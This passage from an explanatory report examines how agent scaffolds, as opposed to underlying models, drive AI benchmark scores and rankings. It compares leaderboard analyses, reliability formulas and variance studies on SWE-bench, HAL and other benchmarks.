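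Using each developer's scaffold rewards companies for their engineering as well as their models. A company with a large product team may have spent years improving its scaffold, while a company that mainly publishes open models may have none that testers would recommend. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran in Claude Code, which its American competitor Anthropic developed for other models. GLM-5.1's score of 4 tasks therefore reflects how well it works with that software. Buyers are paying for the engineering too, but its effect on scores makes the comparison harder to interpret for a government trying to estimate how far one country's models are behind another's. Engineers elsewhere could later build a better scaffold around the same model.

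If a tester runs both models in both kinds of scaffold, the two effects can be separated. For models A and B,

gap in own scaffolds = gap in shared scaffold + (A's gain from its own scaffold − B's gain from its own).

In the shared scaffold, without the prompts, Mythos Preview reached the middle level of ExploitBench on 35 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13, a gap of 22. GPT-5.5 gained 7 in Codex CLI. Lee and Brumley did not run Mythos Preview in Claude Code, where it could have gained at most 6. If Claude Code did not lower its score, Mythos Preview would have led by 15 to 21 flaws with each model in its own developer's scaffold. The missing run would therefore probably not have changed which model ranked higher.

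Cost may be one reason such runs are missing. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt in the shared scaffold, so repeating all 123 attempts would cost about $25,000. The same number of attempts by GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI cost about $1,200. Sums that are small for the companies are large for many university groups, so independent researchers depend on the companies whose models they test.

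### How much to adapt a shared scaffold

Testers who choose a shared scaffold still have to decide what to do when a model performs poorly in it. METR, a non-profit research group that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has faced this problem. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR tested most models in the same scaffold but modified it slightly for o1-preview and o1, two early OpenAI reasoning models.

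If METR had not changed the scaffold, it might have underestimated models that worked differently from their predecessors. However, it changed the scaffold only for those two, and some of the other models might also have improved with a small change. An outside tester has less reason than a developer to favour one company, but it can still spend its time unevenly, for example by working hardest on the models that fail most visibly.

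Epoch AI warns that adapting a scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Testers can limit this risk by repairing only faults that would stop any agent from working, such as a tool call that the scaffold cannot read, and leaving the strategy to the model. This rule would allow a tester to use MiniMax's own interface, but it is unclear whether it would allow prompts to keep going. A model that stops after 14 minutes may have reached the limit of its ability or may only need a prompt to continue, and the tester often cannot tell which without trying one. Publishing the scores from before and after each change, as Lee and Brumley did with their prompts, at least lets readers see how much of a model's score depends on the tester's help.

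## How differences between scaffolds compare with differences between models

If the scaffold usually affects a score more than the model does, a table meant to rank models mostly ranks scaffolds. The tests described so far covered only a few systems at a time, but several research teams have compared the two effects using larger or more systematic sets of results. Their findings seem to contradict each other. Scaffolds account for about 88% of the variation in scores in one set of results and 0.3% in another. Most of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds the teams included and how they measured success.

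### The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Liu and Han) analysed the public results of 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's maintainers publish which of the 500 tasks each system solved, so the team didn't need to run any models. Only 61 entries named their model clearly enough to use. These covered 30 models and 34 scaffolds, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings had a score.

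| What differs between the systems | Gap between best and worst, in points |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, with the same model (median) | 15.6 |
| Model, with the same scaffold (median) | 12.0 |
| Submission date, with the same model and scaffold (median of five cases) | 5.4 |
| Anything, within the top thirty entries | 8.8 |

The largest gap for one model was 29.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and scored from 33.6% to 63.4%.

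These figures are hard to compare directly because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of scores. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's nine scores follow a bell curve, a range of 29.8 points implies an average difference of about 11 points between two random scaffolds. The medians also mix models that ran in two scaffolds with models that ran in many more. The 3.6-point difference between the medians is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds matter more than models. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the two effects are of similar size.

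The 8.8-point spread is narrow partly because it covers only the thirty highest of 134 scores. All 134 range from 0.4% to 79.2%. A typical change of scaffold could still move a system from one end of the top thirty to the other, or out of it.

The gap between two scaffolds also depended on the model, and sometimes so did which scaffold scored higher. A scaffold called epam-ai-run beat another, SWE-agent, by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Other pairs reversed order. For example, epam-ai-run and Agentless changed places between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the gap between them shifted by 15.1 points. Liu and colleagues could test nine such combinations of two scaffolds and two models. In six, the scaffolds' relative performance changed by more than chance could explain, even after a correction for multiple tests. Subtracting a fixed number of points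 for each scaffold therefore can't turn these scores into a ranking of models.

The team also fitted a formula that estimates each score by adding a scaffold effect and a model effect. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. The formula matched the scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.989), but it had 16 adjustable numbers for only 20 scores, so a close fit was nearly guaranteed.

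These gaps don't isolate the effect of changing only the scaffold, because the teams behind the entries chose their own models and scaffolds and put in different amounts of work. Suppose one company spends six months adapting its scaffold to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a university group uses the same model with a scaffold it wrote for GPT-4o. The difference between their scores would look like a scaffold effect on the leaderboard, though much of it may come from the extra months of work. Some teams may also have had earlier or better access to a model.

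Three entries from epam-ai-run, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% on different dates. Repeated runs of the same system usually differ by only a point or two on this benchmark, so most of the 23-point rise probably came from changes to the scaffold or how the team used it.

The records are also old, covering submissions from 2023 to 2025. By 2026, in Liu and Han's controlled runs, a simple scaffold did about as well on this benchmark as a full product.

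### Neighbouring ranks

Since every system faced the same 500 tasks, Liu and colleagues could compare neighbouring entries with a paired test. The test ignores tasks that both systems solved or both failed, and asks whether the remaining tasks favour one system by more than chance would. If *b* tasks went only to the first system and *c* only to the second, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when roughly

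|b − c| ≥ 1.96 √(b + c).

Adjacent entries in the top thirty typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one would have to lead the other by about 15 tasks, or 3 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 adjacent pairs differed significantly.

One reason is that the leading systems succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. The top ten all solved 285 tasks and all failed 51, so their results differed on only 164. The team estimates that separating a typical pair of neighbours at the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. A larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a wider range of systems, separated neighbours better, with 14 of 23 pairs differing significantly.

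Closely ranked systems on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are also hard to tell apart. Among 26 systems on its public leaderboard, chance could explain the difference in 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs, and the systems ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would make the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. Systems further apart in score are easier to distinguish, and about three quarters of all 325 possible pairs could be told apart.

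A one-place lead on either leaderboard is almost no evidence that a developer's model is better, because the scaffold or the choice of tasks could account for the lead.

### How reliably a test ranks models

Adding tasks reduces chance differences, but it can't correct for a scaffold that suits one model better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of each problem remains in a given test, using 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs many models in more than one scaffold. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many agent tests, which the paper uses mainly to check one of its conclusions.

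The team divided the variation in results on HAL into parts. The table combines some of the smaller ones.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 29.9% |
| Some tasks within a benchmark are harder than others | 29.7% |
| Some scaffolds are better than others | 4.0% |
| Some models are better than others | 3.2% |
| Scaffolds do better on some benchmarks or tasks | 8.6% |
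| Models do better on some benchmarks or tasks | 5.5% |
| Models do better in some scaffolds | 2.4% |
| Everything else, including chance | 16.8% |

Models and scaffolds account for similar shares of the variation in total scores, and the odds are about even on which share is larger. There is an estimated 84% probability that scaffolds have a larger effect than models on which tasks get solved. Changing the scaffold can therefore considerably change which tasks get solved while leaving the total score about the same.

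To judge how well a test ranks models, Hardy and colleagues calculate its reliability. In words, this is the variance between models divided by the same variance plus the error left after averaging over scaffolds and tasks. In symbols, for a test that runs every model in the same *s* scaffolds on the same *t* tasks,

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s + V_MT/t + V_E/(s × t)).

V_M is the variance between models' average performance. V_MS is the variance from some models doing better in some scaffolds (the model–scaffold interaction), and V_MT is the variance from some models doing better on some tasks. V_E is the remaining variation, including chance. Reliability runs from 0, where the ranking is noise, to 1, where new scaffolds and tasks would rank the models in the same order.

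The formula does not include the scaffolds' own quality. A scaffold that raises every model's score equally does not change the models' ranking, and neither does a task that is hard for all of them.

Some invented variances show how the formula works. Let V_M be 1, V_MS 0.5, V_MT 1 and V_E 3.29. The last value comes from the statistical model, which measures performance in log-odds, a scale that runs without limits where percentages stop at 0 and 100. On that scale, the basic randomness of a pass-or-fail result has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. With one scaffold and 100 tasks,

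1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.033) ≈ 0.65.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.84 |

With one scaffold, going from 100 tasks to an unlimited number raises reliability only from 0.65 to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the interaction term of 0.5. Adding two more scaffolds instead raises it to 0.84. Even with attempts held at about 100 per model, three scaffolds with 33 tasks each give much higher reliability than one scaffold with 100 tasks.

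If performance follows a bell curve, the test puts about 80% of pairs of models in the right order at a reliability of 0.65 and about 87% at 0.84, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Ranking systems instead of models

For a company that will use a model in only one scaffold, a good fit between the two is part of what the test should measure. The formula for ranking systems therefore moves the scaffold's effects into the top line:

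reliability = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_E)/t).

V_S is the variance between scaffolds, and V_ST is the variance that arises because some scaffolds do better on some tasks. If V_S is 0.5, V_ST is 1, and the other values stay the same, 100 tasks give a reliability of 0.97.

Now suppose a reader uses the same scores to rank models, although each model ran in a different scaffold. Differences in scaffold quality no longer cancel out, because a good scaffold raises only the score of the model run in it. The formula's denominator stays the same, but its numerator now includes only V_M, so the reliability falls to 0.49. The same problem affects a table of developers' own scores when each company used its own scaffold. Such a table may rank the systems almost perfectly and still put about a quarter of the pairs of models in the wrong order. The exact figures depend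 on the invented variances, and developers do not pick scaffolds at random, but adding tasks to the benchmark would not remove the problem.

Hardy and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in the real data. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
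| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
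| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two benchmarks with about 300 tasks are among the worst at ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Adding scaffolds could raise it much more, since each benchmark had only two or three.

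The small number of scaffolds also makes the estimates imprecise. For Online Mind2Web, the team estimates a correlation of 0.15 between models' results in one scaffold and their results in another, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.58. The low figures are specific to the models in the data. If the models had differed more in ability, the same test would have ranked them more reliably.

Using a few tasks from each of many benchmarks is a cheaper way to rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for all of HAL. The Harbor Index data followed a similar pattern. This method suits a reader who wants a general ranking, but a government that wants to measure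 hacking ability can't replace cybersecurity tasks with tasks from other fields.

All of these figures concern the order of models. Safety decisions often depend on whether a score passes a threshold, which is harder to measure reliably because a harder set of tasks or a weaker scaffold can lower every model's score without changing the order. The team found that the scores themselves were less reliable than the order on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. None of the nine is a dangerous-capability test, but the same reasoning applies to such tests. If a developer runs a cybersecurity test in a single scaffold and the model scores just below the threshold, adding tasks would not reveal whether the model would have passed the threshold in another scaffold.

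### Studies that seem to contradict each other

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, also used HAL's results and concluded that, after accounting for cost, scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

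*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The choice of scaffold made almost no difference on average. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model explained 2.7%, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. The rest came from chance and from interactions among these three factors.

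In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 attempts. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient records and working through hospital websites. Differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, differences between scaffolds for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

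At the other extreme, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that scaffolds often matter more than models when the models are similarly capable and the tasks are long. Its small experiment ran three such models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
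| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

On average, the variance between scaffolds for one model was 7.8 times the variance between models in one scaffold. Scaffolds accounted for about 88% of the variation in these nine scores, models for 3%, and the interaction between scaffold and model, which here includes chance variation, for 9%.

The table below sets the results side by side.

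| Study | Models × scaffolds | What varies | Models' share | Scaffolds' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 3 × 3 | average scores | 3% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | average scores | 58% | 12% |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 × 13, mostly unfilled | single attempts, in log-odds | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 3 × 3 | single attempts | 2.7% | 0.3% |
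| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models, several scaffolds per benchmark | scores after allowing for price | smaller | larger |

### Shares of different totals

Much of the contrast between 88% and 0.3% arises because they are percentages of different totals. A single attempt either succeeds or fails, and most of the variation between attempts comes from task difficulty and luck. Even a large gap between two models, such as 60% versus 80% on the same benchmark, explains less than 5% of the variation in single attempts. Averaging over many tasks removes most of the other variation, so the same gap could explain nearly all of the variation in average scores.

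The shares of variance are easier to compare when converted back into points. If about half of all attempts in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* succeeded, the standard deviation was about 8 points between models and 3 points between scaffolds. For the nine scores in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, it was about 0.7 points between models and 4 points between scaffolds. If that study's variance were measured across single attempts instead of the nine scores, the scaffolds' share would fall from 88% to 0.7%.

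Scaffolds changed scores by similar amounts in the two experiments, 3 and 4 points. The result reversed because the models differed much more in one experiment than in the other.

Accounting for price also changes the comparison. Suppose one model costs ten times as much to run as another and scores 15 points higher, and a tenfold increase in spending usually adds 15 points. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues would attribute the whole lead to price rather than the model. This is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its budget, but it is little help in judging which model is more capable, since developers charge more for their better models.

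Their method may also overstate the effect of scaffolds relative to that of models. Most scaffolds in the HAL data ran on only one benchmark, so the analysis could usually estimate a scaffold's effect specifically for that benchmark. It gave each model a single effect across all benchmarks, even if the model was strong on some and weak on others. The team calls its work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under the team's direction.

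Scaffolds can look more or less important under other measures of success. Vats and Golev found that the scaffold changed token use far more than scores, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a smaller effect of the same kind. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

Wang and colleagues separated the accuracy of answers from whether the model gave an answer. For two of their four groups of tasks, they compared scores only on questions the model had answered in every scaffold. In eight of ten cases, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 2 to 6 points on these questions. The share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. With the model Qwen3.6, the ZeroClaw scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at medical calculations, whereas Codex and Claude Code usually produced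 an answer. A scaffold can therefore lower a score a lot without making the model's answers much worse.

### The choice of models

A study of closely matched models will find that the choice of model matters little. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* deliberately used three models that were close together on a public leaderboard, because its argument concerns only such models. The result is therefore relevant to the latest releases from leading companies, which often score within a few points of each other, but not to a comparison between a leading model and one from two years earlier.

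When models have similar scores, chance can also easily reverse their order. The experiment compared three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds, and the models' order changed in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt out of 200. If the three models had been equally good in every scaffold, chance alone would have produced 4.5 reversals on average. Each model's score rose by between 8.5 and 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold, which is much stronger evidence that scaffolds affect scores.

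Adding or removing a single model can change whether models or scaffolds matter more. When Wang and colleagues tested finding facts in patient records, models mattered more than scaffolds across all five models, but scaffolds mattered more across the three they present as their main models. Average scores for those three ranged from 61% to 80%, while averages for the five scaffolds ranged from 51% to 81%.

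The measured interaction between a model and a scaffold is just as sensitive to which other models are tested. In *Harness-Bench*, the model GLM-5.3-Flash appeared to do 4.6 points better in the scaffold Goose than their separate averages would predict. Leaving out one other model, Qwen3.8, reduced the figure to 1.9 points because the prediction uses the average of all the models in the test. Someone who reads that a scaffold "suits" a model should therefore ask which other models the researchers compared it with.

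Differences in the models tested also explain an apparent conflict between two findings on CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues estimate that model rankings are more consistent across scaffolds there than on any other HAL benchmark, with a correlation of 0.85. Gundlach and colleagues found that the models that did best in one of the benchmark's scaffolds, CORE-Agent, tended to do worse than the others in Claude Code. But the Claude Code results covered only Anthropic's models, a small group with similar abilities. The 0.85 correlation comes from 34 models that range from weak to strong, and a weak model will score below a strong one in most scaffolds.

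On GAIA, where both teams had a wider range of models, their results agree. Gundlach and colleagues found that only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order when the scaffold changed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If performance follows a bell curve, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.26 between models' scores with the two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.33.

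### The choice of scaffolds and tasks

A study that includes a very poor scaffold will find large scaffold effects. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the full scaffold could retry failed tool calls, condense a long history and check the model's work, while the minimal one did none of these. All three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were established coding tools. One had only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds, but models had little trouble working around this.

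Much of HAL's data compares a general scaffold with one designed for the benchmark. In the general scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in this scaffold and 68% in SWE-agent, which is designed for such tasks. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 12% and 46%, respectively. These gaps show how much a careless choice of scaffold can lower a score. But a company launching a coding model would use a good scaffold and wouldn't publish the lower score, so the gaps overstate how much two companies' scores are likely to differ because of their scaffolds.

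Scaffolds matter more when a task relies heavily on what they provide. In the medical study, scaffolds and their interaction with models accounted for 40% of the variation in scores on finding facts in patient records, which were too long to fit in the model's context window. Wang and colleagues also built their own scaffold and switched off its features one at a time. Without the feature that condenses earlier history, Qwen3.6's success rate fell by 39 points on the hospital websites but barely changed on medical calculations, which need less context.

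In the same experiment, the effect of changing the scaffold depended on the model. Removing the planning tool lowered gpt-oss's success rate on the hospital websites by 18 points because the model stopped much earlier. Its typical number of turns fell from about 176 to 63. Qwen3.6's success rate did not change, so its lead over gpt-oss would look much larger to a tester whose scaffold had no planning tool.

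Two further studies found that the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold and the tasks. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the scaffold reversed the order of some models on the same benchmark, although one scaffold, OpenCode, worked about equally well for all three models tested with it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three sets of tasks, and both the ranking of models and the best scaffold for each model depended on the set. It ran each task only once and did not give every combination the same tools and budget, so chance or these other settings may explain some of the changes.

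As in Starace's GAIA experiment, some scaffold effects appear for only one model. The average effect of the scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* was only 0.3%, but the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold, Pi, than in the other two. A developer that tested Inkling in Pi would have published a noticeably low score, which could not have been predicted from the average effect.

### The choice of statistical method

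Even with the same data, the shares can depend on how researchers calculate them. Hardy and colleagues applied five methods to each HAL benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, they got these results:

| Method | Scaffolds' share | Models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 6% |
| Linear, Bayesian | 65% | 3% |
| Logistic | 10% | 27% |
| Logistic, Bayesian | 26% | 14% |
| Based on distances between results | 7% | 12% |

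Scaffolds matter more than models under three of the methods and less under two. The linear methods treat success and failure as ordinary numbers, while the logistic methods are designed for results with only two possible values. The Bayesian versions start with an assumption about how large each effect could plausibly be and adjust it to fit the data. Hardy and colleagues prefer the Bayesian logistic method because it handles very high and very low scores better and shows how uncertain each estimate is.

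The methods disagree so much because the benchmark had only two scaffolds, and 22 of its 24 models ran in just one of them. Comparing two scaffolds can show whether one is better, but it gives very little information about how much scaffolds differ in general, so each method's answer depends heavily on its assumptions. Running the same 24 models in three or four more scaffolds would help answer the question more than a better formula would.
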